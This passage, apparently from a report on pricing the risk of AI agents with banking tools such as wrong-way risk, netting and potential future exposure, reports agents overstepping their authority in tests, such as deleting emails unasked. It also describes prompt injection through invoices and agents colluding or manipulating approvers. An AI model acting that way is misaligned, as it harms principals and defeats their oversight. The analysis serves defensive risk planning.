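The formula links risk to autonomy, because an agent that takes more steps before anyone reviews its work has more chances to do harm. Doubling T less than doubles the probability. Going from 40 to 80 payments, for example, raises it from 3.9% to about 7.7%. In general, if P is the probability over T steps, the probability over 2T steps is P × (2 − P), which is always less than 2P. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore mistaken when they remark that, for small h, doubling T raises the probability super-linearly, meaning that it more than doubles.

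The probability could more than double if the hazard rose in longer runs. If the longer day raised h from 0.001 to 0.0015, for example, the probability over 80 payments would be about 11.3%, nearly three times the original.

Evidence on this comes mostly from tests of whether agents complete tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant hazard, which would give each agent a half-life. Success rates on longer tasks later proved to fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, and Ord concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

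*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success rates cannot support that conclusion, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks have a high hazard and half a low one, both constant. Agents fail nearly all the long tasks with a high hazard, so most successes on long tasks come from those with a low hazard, and the overall success rate falls more and more slowly as length increases. The hazard therefore appears to decline even though it is constant within every task.

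In four experiments, Zhao then tested two AI models directly by asking for twice as many steps and comparing accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version each time. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a hazard that accelerates over long runs. A company should therefore be wary of applying a hazard measured in short tests to a full working day.

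These experiments measured failure at a task, which may harm nobody. *BABA-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. Its simulated agents arrange care for patients and need permission for some steps. Among runs that achieved the required outcomes, the median first breach of permission came 42% of the way through, roughly what a constant hazard would produce. Runs with a breach averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for runs without one. Longer runs offer more opportunities to break a rule, but a breach may also lengthen a run by creating extra work.

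### Wrong-way risk in banking

Multiplying three averages gives the right expected loss only if the underlying quantities vary independently. Banks worry about wrong-way risk, the tendency of exposure to grow in the same conditions that make default likely.

If the floating rate rises to 5%, the company with the $10 million swap has an exposure of $433,000 to the bank, and if the rate falls to 3%, it has none. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, the bank's average probability of default is 1%, and the company would lose 60% of its exposure if the bank defaulted. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $216,500, or about $1,300. But a rise in rates may also weaken the bank. If its probability of default is 1.5% when rates rise and 0.5% when they fall, the average is still 1%, but the expected loss is about $1,950.

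This is general wrong-way risk, which the Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) ties to market-wide conditions. Specific wrong-way risk comes from the nature of the deals with one counterparty. For example, a bank might pay a company for the right to sell it the company's own shares at a fixed price. That right is worth most when the company is close to collapse and least able to pay.

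Recoveries can worsen at the same time, because collateral often loses value in a recession. The Basel Committee therefore asks large banks that estimate their own LGD to use figures that reflect a downturn if losses are likely to be worse then.

### An attack on the invoice agent

Nagaraj and Lee argue that wrong-way risk is more severe for agents because a single attack can worsen every factor. An attacker might raise the hazard by hiding instructions in an invoice that the agent reads (prompt injection). The attacker can also lower recoverability by suppressing logs and moving the money before staff react, and then widen the blast radius by gaining further permissions.

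Suppose that the invoice agent comes under attack on one day in 100, with the following invented figures:

| | Ordinary day | Day of an attack | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per payment | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| Probability of a harmful payment | 3.9% | 87% | 4.8% |
| Share of the money not recovered | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.404 |
| Money within reach | $5,000 | $200,000 | $6,950 |
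| Expected harm | $78 | $139,000 | $1,470 |

Multiplying the averages for probability, unrecovered share and reach gives an expected harm of about $134 a day. The true average is $1,470, eleven times as much, because the three factors are high on the same days.

The company can still use the formula if it averages severity and reach over only the days when harm occurs. A harmful payment happens on 4.8% of days, and the average loss on those days is about $31,000, so the expected loss is about $1,470 a day. But the company needs records of harmful days, including attacks, and may have very few.

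### The simulation

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes of a customer-operations agent, each with 12 consequential steps and a 3% chance of an attack. An attack raised the hazard of a financially harmful action from 0.004 to 0.18 per step, cut recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25 and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. By the formula, the probability of at least one harmful action in an episode rises from about 5% to 91%. The simulation also included rare, irreversible transfers with a median size of $80,000, which attacks made more likely.

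| Financial loss per episode | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss if the factors were independent | $838 |
| True expected loss | $1,775 |
| 99% value-at-risk | $16,764 |
| 99.9% value-at-risk | $373,084 |

Treating the factors as independent understated the average loss by more than half. The error matters even more for rare, large losses. One episode in a thousand lost more than $373,084, about 210 times the true average. Among the worst 1% of episodes, 98% involved an attack.

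The expected shortfall at the 99% level, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes, was about $166,000. Those episodes therefore contributed about $1,660 of the $1,775 average loss per episode. A principal who saw only the other 99% would see an average loss of about $115 per episode.

Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters to illustrate the theory and did not calibrate them to any real deployment. They also built the joint movement of the factors into the simulation, so its results show how much that movement could matter but are not evidence that it occurs in real attacks. The factors can also offset each other. Staff are probably more likely to notice a mistaken payment of $50,000 than one of $50, so recoverability may improve with the amount when the error is an ordinary one.

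### Why incident records cannot supply the hazard

Banks estimate default rates by following many borrowers and counting how many default. Estimating h the same way requires counting both the harmful actions and all the actions that could have been harmful.

Public incident records supply at most the first. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 disclosures of failures and weaknesses involving AI systems. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those, or 24%, caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the 24% as a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. The figure also depends on who reports. Only 2 of the 199 weaknesses that researchers disclosed to vendors had caused harm, compared with 87 of the 92 failures that happened without an attacker. The registry also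 can't be used to estimate the size of harm in dollars, because too few records include financial losses.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Controlled tests count every run. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents go beyond what their principal asked. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of overstepping. For each task, they specified the principal's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. In one task, an agent may read a forum to find the cause of a programming error but may not post there from the principal's account.

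The test environment did not block the forbidden actions, so the agents had to infer the limits from their instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations, and higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Another AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with the model about overstepping in 97.

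It would be wrong to replace the 3.9% in the invoice example with 19.2%, which would raise the expected harm from $78 to $384. Overstepping often does no direct harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete. The agent deletes some itself, but they are old promotions. Tasks in which the forbidden action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy accounted for 36.6% of all the overstepping. An agent can also do harm without overstepping. The invoice agent would stay within its instructions if it paid a convincing forgery of an approved supplier's invoice.

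The rate also depends on the tasks the researchers chose, each of which contained a kind of pressure that had led a real agent to overstep, or a variation on one. The wording of the prompt matters too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never exceeded its authority when the prompt stated its permissions, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.51% for coding agents on harmless requests, close to the figure from Zhang and colleagues. But its scenarios were also designed to provoke overstepping, so the agreement is weak evidence about ordinary work.

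Comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall rate. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 91 pairs of tasks, where overstepping would cause direct harm in one task of each pair but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A principal therefore cannot count on agents to be much more careful when more is at stake.

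In another 87 pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious instructions, which suggests that attacks may not be the main danger. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents, similarly attributes most harm to agents' own decisions. Such decisions can create wrong-way risk without an attacker. For example, an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may delete data more freely when the deletion would do the most damage.

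### What a company's own records can show

A company can also estimate the hazard from its own agent's payments. If staff check 3,000 payments and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the hazard under those conditions is below 0.001. The invoice agent makes that many payments in 75 days. But if attacks occur on one day in 100, there is a 47% chance that none occurs in those 75 days. The company would then have a sound estimate for ordinary days but no information about the attacks, which account for about 95% of the expected harm in the example.

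Data from larger deployments would include more rare events, but few companies publish it. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from its own deliberate tests.

### Listing the harms one by one

A single product suits one kind of harm, but the invoice agent can also leak records, delete invoices and redirect other people's payments. The Delegation Risk Framework, a website written mainly by Ozzie Gooen with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, handles this by listing the harms separately. It defines delegation exposure as the set of all the ways in which a delegation could cause damage, which it calls harm modes. Exposure in this sense is a list, whereas in banking it is an amount of money. Delegation risk is the total expected cost of the list:

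delegation risk = Σ P(harm mode) × damage(harm mode).

With invented probabilities and damages, a list for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Harm mode | Probability per day | Damage | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payment | 3.9% | $2,000 | $78 |
| Theft through changed bank details | 0.01% | $150,000 | $15 |
| Leak of 10,000 records | 0.01% | $250,000 | $25 |
| Permanent loss of invoices | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20 |
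| Total | | | $138 |

The list includes the change of bank details, which the $200,000 payment ceiling left out, and lets the company match each harm to a remedy. The framework's *Glossary* distinguishes accidents, such as bugs and errors, from defection, in which an agent pursues goals that conflict with its principal's. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes but might be better at pursuing the wrong goals, so an upgrade could lower some entries and raise others.

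Gooen describes the framework as exploratory and untested, and warns on the *About This Site* page that some details may be wrong. One worked example gives the wrong total. A research assistant made of three components has a total risk of $1,770, including $100 from the possible release of malicious code. A check that catches 99% of such releases would reduce that $100 to $1, so the total should fall to $1,671. The published total is $671, which would be right only if the check also removed the $1,000 risk from buggy code.

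The list of harms has to be complete, because the total leaves out any harm that nobody thought of. Gooen acknowledges in the Delegation Risk Framework that a system with unknown capabilities will also have unknown harm modes. This matters more for agents than for loans, because a lender knows that the harm will be a failure to repay.

Expected costs can be added even when the harms are related, as long as each damage figure is the average for the cases in which that harm occurs. But the total does not show whether the harms tend to occur together. If the theft and the leak are independent, the chance of both on the same day is one in 100 million. If the same attack always causes both, the chance is one in 10,000, and the company would lose $400,000 in a day. The expected cost is $138 a day in either case.

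## Netting: when one permission offsets another

A company's list of harms grows with each entry, but some permissions seem to make others safer. An agent that can send and recall a payment looks less dangerous than one that can only send it, so the company might want to subtract the recall from the payment. Banks net derivatives in this way, but only under strict conditions.

### Close-out netting

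Suppose a company has three contracts with the same bank, worth +$10 million, −$7 million and +$2 million to the company. If the bank defaults, it owes the company $12 million on two of the contracts, and the company owes the bank $7 million on the other. With Vᵢ as the value of each contract to the company,

gross exposure = Σ max(Vᵢ, 0) = 10 + 0 + 2 = $12 million

net exposure = max(Σ Vᵢ, 0) = max(10 − 7 + 2, 0) = $5 million.

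Close-out netting lets the company count only the $5 million. Mengle (2010), in *The Importance of Close-Out Netting*, divides the procedure into three steps. The surviving party terminates the contracts, works out what each would cost to replace, and combines the results into a single balance.

If the failed bank pays 40% of its debts, the company claims $5 million and loses $3 million. Without netting, it must pay the $7 million in full and then wait, possibly for years, for 40% of the $12 million. It would lose $7.2 million.

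The danger is that the administrator of the bankrupt bank will enforce the contract that favours the bank and reject the other two, a practice known as cherry-picking. The Basel Committee's *Basle Capital Accord* (1995) therefore lets a bank use the net figure in its capital calculations only if:

- one agreement turns all the contracts into a single legal obligation, so that only the balance is due if a party fails;
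- written legal opinions conclude that the courts in every relevant jurisdiction would uphold the agreement;
- the bank keeps the agreement under review in case the law changes;
- the agreement has no walkaway clause, which would let the surviving party pay little or nothing even when it owes money on balance.

If any supervisor involved doubts that the agreement is enforceable, the bank must use the gross figure. Many countries had to change their bankruptcy laws to make netting reliable, and Mengle counted 37 that had done so by early 2010.

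Mengle quotes critics who object that netting moves risk onto other people. In the example, netting leaves the company $4.2 million better off and the bank's other creditors worse off by the same amount. Net exposure measures what one party could lose, which may differ from the total harm.

### Partial credit for future exposure

The $5 million is only today's balance. Under the Basel Committee's older current exposure method, a bank added an allowance for future changes, called an add-on, which was a percentage of each contract's face value. For netted contracts the formula was

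A_net = 0.4 × A_gross + 0.6 × NGR × A_gross,

where A_gross is the sum of the separate add-ons and NGR, the net-to-gross ratio, is today's net exposure divided by today's gross exposure.

Suppose the three contracts are interest rate swaps with three years left and a face value of $200 million each. The Committee's factor for such swaps was 0.5%, so each has an add-on of $1 million and A_gross is $3 million. The net-to-gross ratio is 5/12, which gives

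A_net = 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (5/12) × 3 = $1.95 million.

The total exposure is then $6.95 million, compared with $15 million without netting. Full credit for netting would have cut the add-on to $1.25 million.

The Committee held back part of the credit because today's offset may not last. Two contracts worth +$10 million and −$10 million have a net-to-gross ratio of zero. But if one depends on dollar interest rates and the other on euro rates, they could be worth +$13 million and −$9 million next month, leaving $4 million at risk. The Basel Committee's *Basle Capital Accord* (1994) proposed the formula with equal weights of 0.5. It describes the ratio as a rough proxy and notes that the add-on can never fall to zero. Banks complained that the proposal gave them too little credit, and the Committee raised the second weight to 0.6.

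The formula is also crude in the other direction, because two exactly opposite contracts would still have 40% of their gross add-on. A later method, described by the BIS, takes more account of what the contracts depend on and allows offsetting only within a "hedging set" of related contracts.

### An argument for netting permissions

No published scheme for agents appears to net permissions in this way, but the banking rules suggest how an argument for doing so would run:

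1. The two powers concern the same harm.
2. The offset and the harm have the same unit of measurement.
3. The offset still works when the agent has failed.
4. Therefore, the principal needs to count only the balance.

The third premise is the hardest to satisfy, because a permission differs from a contract. The company owes the $7 million on its losing swap whether it likes it or not. A permission is more like an option, which the agent can leave unused. Giving an agent another permission therefore cannot reduce the greatest harm it could do, since it can still do everything it could do before. If A and B are sets of permissions and B includes all of A,

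greatest harm(A) ≤ greatest harm(B).

An attacker who controls the invoice agent can use the permission to pay and ignore the permission to recall, just as an administrator can cherry-pick contracts. To satisfy the third premise, an offset must work without the agent's cooperation.

### Recalls, backups and approvals

A recall right satisfies the first two premises because the payment and the recovery involve the same money. If accounts staff hold the right and recover 60% of the money in mistaken payments, as in the earlier example, the company would expect to lose $80,000 of a day's $200,000.

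That $80,000 is the residual loss, the average loss left after recovery. If a thief has already moved the money, the company loses all $200,000. Nagaraj and Lee's formula for expected harm already multiplies by the unrecovered share, 0.4, so if the company also reduced the blast radius to $80,000, it would count the recall twice and get a loss of $32,000, which is far too low.

If the agent holds the recall right instead, the right may still help with honest mistakes that the agent notices. It offers no protection when an attacker controls the agent, which is when the largest losses are likely.

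A backup matches the harm more closely than a recall does, because a restored invoice is identical to the deleted one. It satisfies the third premise if the agent cannot reach it and staff notice the deletion within 30 days. If the agent can also erase the backup or shorten the 30-day limit, the company should give the backup no credit. A backup offsets only the loss of records, not a leak, and may make a leak more likely by giving thieves a second copy to steal.

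Removing a permission is more reliable than offsetting it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. A company that rarely needs the agent to delete invoices could withhold that permission until a task requires it.

A second approver lowers the probability of a harmful payment but does not recover any money. If the approver stops 90% of harmful payments, the invoice agent's expected harm on an ordinary day falls from $78 to about $8, but a harmful payment that gets through still costs as much as before. The 90% may be too optimistic. An approver who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice will probably miss any error that the summary repeats, and an attacker can write the invoice to mislead the approver as well.

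### Long and short positions

Netting is easiest to see with a trading agent. Suppose the agent owns 1,000 shares of a company at $100 each and has sold short 900 shares of the same company, which means it borrowed and sold them and must buy them back later. If the price falls by $10, the agent's principal loses $10,000 on the shares it owns and gains $9,000 on the shares it sold short. The gross position is $190,000 and the net position is $10,000.

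All three premises hold for changes in the share price. Both positions depend on the same price, both are in dollars, and both remain in place if the agent stops working. If the short position were in a competitor's shares, the offset would be only approximate, because the two prices could move differently.

Even here, netting applies to the positions the agent has taken, not to its authority to trade. An agent that can buy back the 900 shares can turn a net position of $10,000 into one of $100,000 with a single order. A limit on the net position would stop that order only if the agent could not change or evade the limit.

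The company can therefore net open positions in the same asset literally. It should treat recalls and backups as reducing the residual loss if someone other than the agent controls them, and approvals as reducing the probability of a loss. If the agent also controls the recall or backup, the company should assume the full loss when it plans for an attack. Diversification is different because it relies on many agents not failing at the same time.

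### When permissions add up to more than their sum

Permissions can also make one another more dangerous. An agent that can only read 10,000 private records, or only send messages outside, cannot leak the records, but an agent with both permissions can. That leak is priced at $250,000 in the earlier list of harms.

A simple way to express this is

combination effect = harm(A and B) − harm(A) − harm(B).

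The effect is negative when one power offsets the other and positive when they compound.

The invoice agent also has two permissions that compound each other. With only the permission to pay, it could misdirect $200,000 a day, and the company would expect to lose $80,000 of that. With only the permission to change bank details, it could divert the staff's $150,000. The two losses add up to $230,000.

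With both permissions, the agent can replace a supplier's account number with a thief's and then send the payment. The list of approved suppliers no longer protects the company, because it contains suppliers' names, not the owners of their accounts. If the thief returns nothing, the company loses $350,000, so the combination effect is $120,000.

A review that examines one permission at a time will miss this. The invoice agent's four permissions form only six pairs, but 20 permissions form 190. Some dangers also require three or more permissions or involve several agents.

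### The theory of least autonomy

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program has only the permissions its task requires. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is not enough for agents. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access, which Parisel calls gatekeeping. An agent's reach may also depend on what other agents do with its output (composition).

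Parisel's theory starts by arranging a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and individual files or systems below. The distance between two actions depends on how far up the tree one must go to find a unit that contains both of the resources involved:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of that shared unit, counting the top of the tree as zero, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for sensitive resources. Actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. The distance d measures how far apart two actions are within the company, not how much money or data they can reach, although Parisel calls it a "compositional blast radius".

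In Parisel's worked example, where F is 1.75, two resources in different parts of the finance department are 0.055 apart. A finance resource and an engineering resource are 0.219 apart, and resources in different top-level divisions are 0.875 apart.

The next step is to draw an arrow from agent U to agent V if the greatest distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold, θ, and either V can read something that U can write or the two can communicate directly. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. Parisel presents this as a deliberately cautious assumption, since an agent that can influence another may not be able to control it.

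A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- no agent's effective autonomy includes two actions that are further apart than a set budget;
- the company has explicitly authorised every arrow;
- no pair of agents forms a pattern that Parisel calls collusion, whether or not the agents intend to cooperate.

Collusion takes three forms. In authorization composition, an agent can approve another agent's access and influence what that agent does. In decision manipulation, an agent that wants access can influence the agent that decides whether to approve it. In cross-domain composition, influence between agents combines powers that company policy keeps separate, such as access to test systems and access to live ones.

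The example includes a case of decision manipulation, in which one agent writes evidence into a queue and a second agent reads it to decide whether to release a file to the first. Each agent's effective autonomy spans a distance of 0.219, well within the budget of 0.5, so neither looks dangerous alone. The theory flags the pair because the first agent can shape the evidence that its own access depends on. An approval step for the invoice agent would have the same weakness if the approver were another agent relying on the invoice agent's summaries.

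But with the settings in Parisel's example, the theory would probably miss that case. If both agents worked entirely within finance, the distance between their actions could be at most 0.0625, below the threshold of 0.219, so there would be no arrow between them and no collusion to report. Lowering θ would reveal the pair but also add arrows elsewhere, giving staff more cases to review.

The budget would also miss the invoice agent's power to change a supplier's bank details and then pay. If the supplier file and the payment system are both in finance, the two actions are close together. The danger might show up separately as a failure to divide duties, but only if a security engineer had recorded that the supplier file controls where payments go. Parisel acknowledges that d is the same for reading a resource and deleting it, and that the theory leaves out financial loss, the order of actions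 and delays in revoking access.

So far, the theory's only support is this invented example, and it produces warnings for a person to review rather than amounts of money. It is most useful for finding combinations that a company should examine before pricing them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) identifies the same problem as Parisel but proposes a different solution. It keeps ordinary permissions and adds a veto over the whole task, because a permitted action may rest on evidence that is out of date or has no clear source.

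### Société Générale's fictitious offsets

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up a position of €49 billion in stock index futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the stock market. The bank sold the position over three days and lost €6.4 billion. After subtracting hidden profits of €1.5 billion from 2007, it put the total loss at €4.9 billion.

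*Mission Green* (2008), the report by Société Générale's internal inspectors, explains how the position stayed hidden. Kerviel entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so the bank's systems showed little net risk. The inspectors found 947 of them. His desk had a net risk limit of €125 million, and his manager checked it properly, but the check included the fictitious trades. If these trades had exactly offset the €49 billion position, the net figure would have been zero and the gross figure €98 billion.

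The recorded trades appeared to satisfy the first two premises for netting because they concerned the same market risk and were in the same currency. They failed the third because no counterparty owed the bank anything. Kerviel could also enter and cancel the offsetting trades himself. He often chose trades that started weeks later. The bank did not confirm these with the other party until a few days before the start date, and he cancelled them before anyone checked.

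A large gross position was not suspicious in itself. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) explains that desks like Kerviel's often bought one portfolio and sold a very similar one, which earned a small profit on a large face value with little risk. A low limit on gross positions would have obstructed this legitimate business. But €49 billion was far out of proportion to the trading that Kerviel said produced more than half of his official 2007 profits. That trading was in competitors' warrants, a type of option, and the desk's entire business in them from July to December had a face value of €916 million.

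The inspectors found that the bank had no control on positions with a high face value, and judged that such a control, along with other checks the bank lacked, would probably have exposed the fraud. An update to the trading handbook, written in January 2008 but not yet circulated, called for daily checks of both net and gross positions. After the fraud the bank introduced limits on face value, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*.

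Most of this account comes from the bank's own investigation. PwC (2008), which the bank's directors hired to advise them, relied on the inspectors' findings and did not formally review their work. PwC added that staff were not checking whether the desk's risks, profits and positions were consistent, which comparing gross and net figures would have helped them do.

The fraud came to light when staff questioned whether the bank was entitled to net the trades. On 15 January a capital calculation produced an unexpectedly high figure for eight of the fictitious trades. An accountant asked Kerviel whether the bank could net them, and he replied ten minutes later that it could. Two days later, colleagues asked for a signed contract or other legally valid evidence. He sent a forged email instead. That weekend the bank contacted the supposed counterparty and learned that the trades did not exist.

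A trading agent could create a similar false offset without intending to deceive. Suppose it buys $1 million of shares, sends an order to sell short the same amount, and records both trades as complete. If the exchange rejects the short sale, the agent's log shows a net position of zero while its principal has $1 million at risk. The log's gross figure of $2 million would at least show how much depends on the offset being real. The principal should take the net figure from the broker's records, which the agent cannot edit.

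## Potential future exposure: what an agent could do before it is stopped

The broker's records show what a trading agent has at risk now. Its principal also needs to know how much more the agent could put at risk before somebody notices a failure and stops it. Banks face a similar problem with derivatives, because a contract worth little today may be worth a lot by the time the other party defaults. They estimate that later amount with potential future exposure (PFE).

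### How banks calculate the quantile

For a group of contracts whose total value at a future time t is V(t), the 95% PFE is

PFE(t) = the smallest x for which P(max(V(t), 0) ≤ x) ≥ 0.95.

Potential future exposure is the amount that exposure at a given future time will not exceed in 95 cases out of 100. Some banks use 99% instead. As with current exposure, negative values count as zero.

According to the Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), most banks calculate PFE by simulation:

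1. Generate a large number of scenarios for interest rates, exchange rates and other prices.
2. Revalue every contract in each scenario, at each of many future dates.
3. Net the contracts that one netting agreement covers, subtract any collateral, and set negative results to zero.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the results for each date.
5. Plot those percentiles over time to get the exposure profile.

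A simple swap does not need a simulation. Suppose the company has just entered a new five-year swap with a notional amount of $10 million, and the change in the floating rate after t years follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √t percentage points. If the company discounts future savings at 5%, the profile is:

| Years from now | Years left on the swap | 95% PFE | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
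| 1 | 4 | $583,000 | $141,000 |
| 2 | 3 | $633,000 | $154,000 |
| 3 | 2 | $530,000 | $128,000 |
| 4 | 1 | $313,000 | $76,000 |
| 5 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The exposure rises at first because rates have had more time to move, then falls because fewer payments remain. An agent's permission has no end date unless someone sets one.

### The Basel formula

Banks that lack approval to use their own models must use a fixed formula. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach to counterparty credit risk* sets it out for each group of contracts under one netting agreement:

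exposure = 1.4 × (replacement cost + multiplier × add-on).

Replacement cost is current exposure after collateral, max(V − C, 0). V is the value of the contracts, and C is the value of the collateral the bank holds, reduced to allow for a fall in its price.

The add-on is an allowance for growth in the exposure. For a single interest rate swap it is

add-on = notional amount × duration × maturity factor × 0.5%.

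Duration measures how strongly the swap's value responds to interest rates. It is 4.42 for a swap with five years left. The maturity factor reflects how long the exposure has to grow. It is 1 for a swap that has at least a year left and no agreement to exchange collateral as its value changes. The 0.5% is the Committee's allowance for interest rate volatility.

The multiplier reduces the add-on when the bank has some protection against growth, either because it holds spare collateral or because the contracts are currently worth less than zero. The Basel Committee's *The standardised approach for measuring counterparty credit risk exposures* (2014) defines it as

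multiplier = min(1, 0.05 + 0.95 × e^((V − C) / (1.9 × add-on))).

The multiplier cannot fall below 5%, so no amount of collateral brings the exposure to zero. The factor of 1.4 comes from the rules for banks that use their own models.

The swap from the earlier example has five years left and is worth $433,000. A bank in the company's position, with no collateral, would have an add-on of $10 million × 4.42 × 1 × 0.5%, or about $221,000, and an exposure of 1.4 × ($433,000 + $221,000), or about $916,000. If the swap were worth −$433,000, the replacement cost would be zero and the multiplier about 0.39, but the exposure would still be about $120,000 because the swap could regain its value.

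The Basel Committee calls the product of the multiplier and the add-on "PFE", although it is not a quantile. The Committee calibrated the add-ons to an average exposure over one year, adjusted so that it never falls from one date to the next. In the table above, the average is about a quarter of the 95% quantile. Anyone who uses the term for agents therefore has to choose whether it means an average or a high quantile.

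### The time needed to close out

Many counterparties hand over collateral every day as their contracts change in value. If one of them defaults, the bank is exposed only to changes in value between the last exchange of collateral and when it has closed out the contracts and replaced its hedges. Bankers call this interval the margin period of risk.

The Basel Committee sets a minimum margin period of ten business days for contracts that are not with a clearing house and have daily exchanges of collateral. The minimum is 20 days if the group has more than 5,000 contracts, or if any of the contracts would be hard to replace or the collateral hard to sell. The minimum also doubles for six months if the bank had more than two collateral disputes in the previous six months that lasted longer than the margin period.

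For these contracts, the maturity factor is 1.5 × √(margin period in years). A margin period of ten days in a year of 250 business days gives 1.5 × √0.04 = 0.3. If the collateral fully covers the $433,000 and the counterparty must top it up however small the change, the exposure on the swap falls from $916,000 to about $93,000.

Doubling the period to 20 days raises the exposure by only 41%, to about $131,000. The formula uses a square root because interest rates move both up and down, so some of the movements cancel out. A failed agent's payments are unlikely to cancel out.

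### A version for agents

The following counterpart for agents is a construction by analogy, not an established metric. A company would start by listing the harmful actions the agent could take with its current permissions. For each one it would need the highest rate that the settings allow, the residual loss from a single action, and the close-out period, which is the time between the last moment of normal control and the moment the loss stops growing. Then

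ceiling = Σ (rate × residual loss per action × close-out period).

If the company recovers nothing, it could lose up to $200,000 through the invoice agent's own payments if it stops the agent after one day, and up to $600,000 if it takes three days. If the agent also uses its dormant power over bank details to redirect the staff's payments of $150,000 a day, the company could lose up to $1.05 million in three days (3 × $350,000).

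Recovering the usual 60% of mistaken payments would reduce the $600,000 to $240,000, but a ceiling used to plan for attacks should be calculated with no recovery.

Tripling the close-out period triples this ceiling, whereas under the Basel formula it would raise the exposure on the swap by only about 73%. Slow detection therefore increases exposure proportionally more for an agent than for a portfolio of swaps.

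Very fast detection may not help, because the agent might make all 40 payments within a minute. If the limit resets at midnight, the agent could make 40 payments just before and 40 just after, for a total of $400,000. Requiring at least 12 minutes between payments would still allow 40 in an eight-hour day, but a company that stopped the agent within ten minutes could then lose at most one payment of $5,000.

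The loss can continue after the company revokes the agent's access. Suppose the company shuts the agent out after three days but corrects the suppliers' bank details only after ten. The agent's own payments stop at $600,000, but staff have sent another $1.5 million to the thief, so the loss is $2.1 million. The margin period likewise continues after the bank has ended the contracts, until it has replaced its hedges.

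Other harms grow at different rates. The loss from deleted invoices may jump on the day the backup expires. A leak can be complete within minutes, and stopping the agent afterwards does not undo it.

Nagaraj and Lee offer a proof that neither detection nor rollback can keep extreme irreversible losses within an acceptable limit, however much a company spends on them. But the proof assumes most of its conclusion, because it takes for granted that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action. In the simulation before the proof, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including irreversible transfers. Whether the assumption holds depends on the company's systems. It holds for payments that leave the bank at once, but not if the company queues each payment for an hour so that someone can cancel it.

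### From a ceiling to a quantile

The $1.05 million is the most the company could lose on these payments in three days if its limits hold. A quantile also requires probabilities, which a bank can estimate from decades of interest rate data, but the company has no comparable history for its agent.

The definition of PFE must also specify which cases to include. In the earlier example with attacks, a harmful payment occurs on 4.8% of days, so the 95% quantile of losses over all days is zero, which is correct but useless. The Basel Committee describes PFE as exposure conditional on the counterparty's default, and the agent version should likewise be conditional on a failure.

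Suppose the company makes these guesses about how a failure would unfold:

| Course of the failure | Loss before recovery | Probability, given a failure | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad payment | $5,000 | 70% | 70% |
| A full day of bad payments | $200,000 | 22% | 92% |
| Three days of bad payments | $600,000 | 6% | 98% |
| Three days, with changed bank details | $1,050,000 | 2% | 100% |

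The average loss is about $105,000, the 95% quantile is $600,000 and the 99% quantile is $1.05 million. If the company moves four percentage points of probability from the three-day case to the one-day case, the average falls by only $16,000, but the 95% quantile drops to $200,000. Confirming a four-point difference would take records of a few hundred failures, so a company that reports a PFE for its agent should publish the probabilities behind it.

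A quantile can also improve while the worst cases stay the same. Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 per episode for their simulated agent and then added more and more review and rollback. The 99% quantile eventually fell below the limit. The expected shortfall, which averages the worst 1% of episodes, never did, because each irreversible transfer that got through still cost about $80,000. Some banks already measure future exposure with expected shortfall instead of a quantile.

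Attackers add a further difficulty because they choose what happens and have no reason to follow past frequencies. Nagaraj and Lee propose planning for the worst attack within an adversary's means. They expect the most dangerous attack to be the one that does the most harm for the resources it requires, which may be less extreme than the worst imaginable. In their simulation, a moderate attack that worsened several factors at once exceeded every limit, by 1.5 to 2.3 times, while some larger changes to a single factor exceeded only one limit or none. The parameters are illustrative, but the results suggest that a company should also test its controls together.

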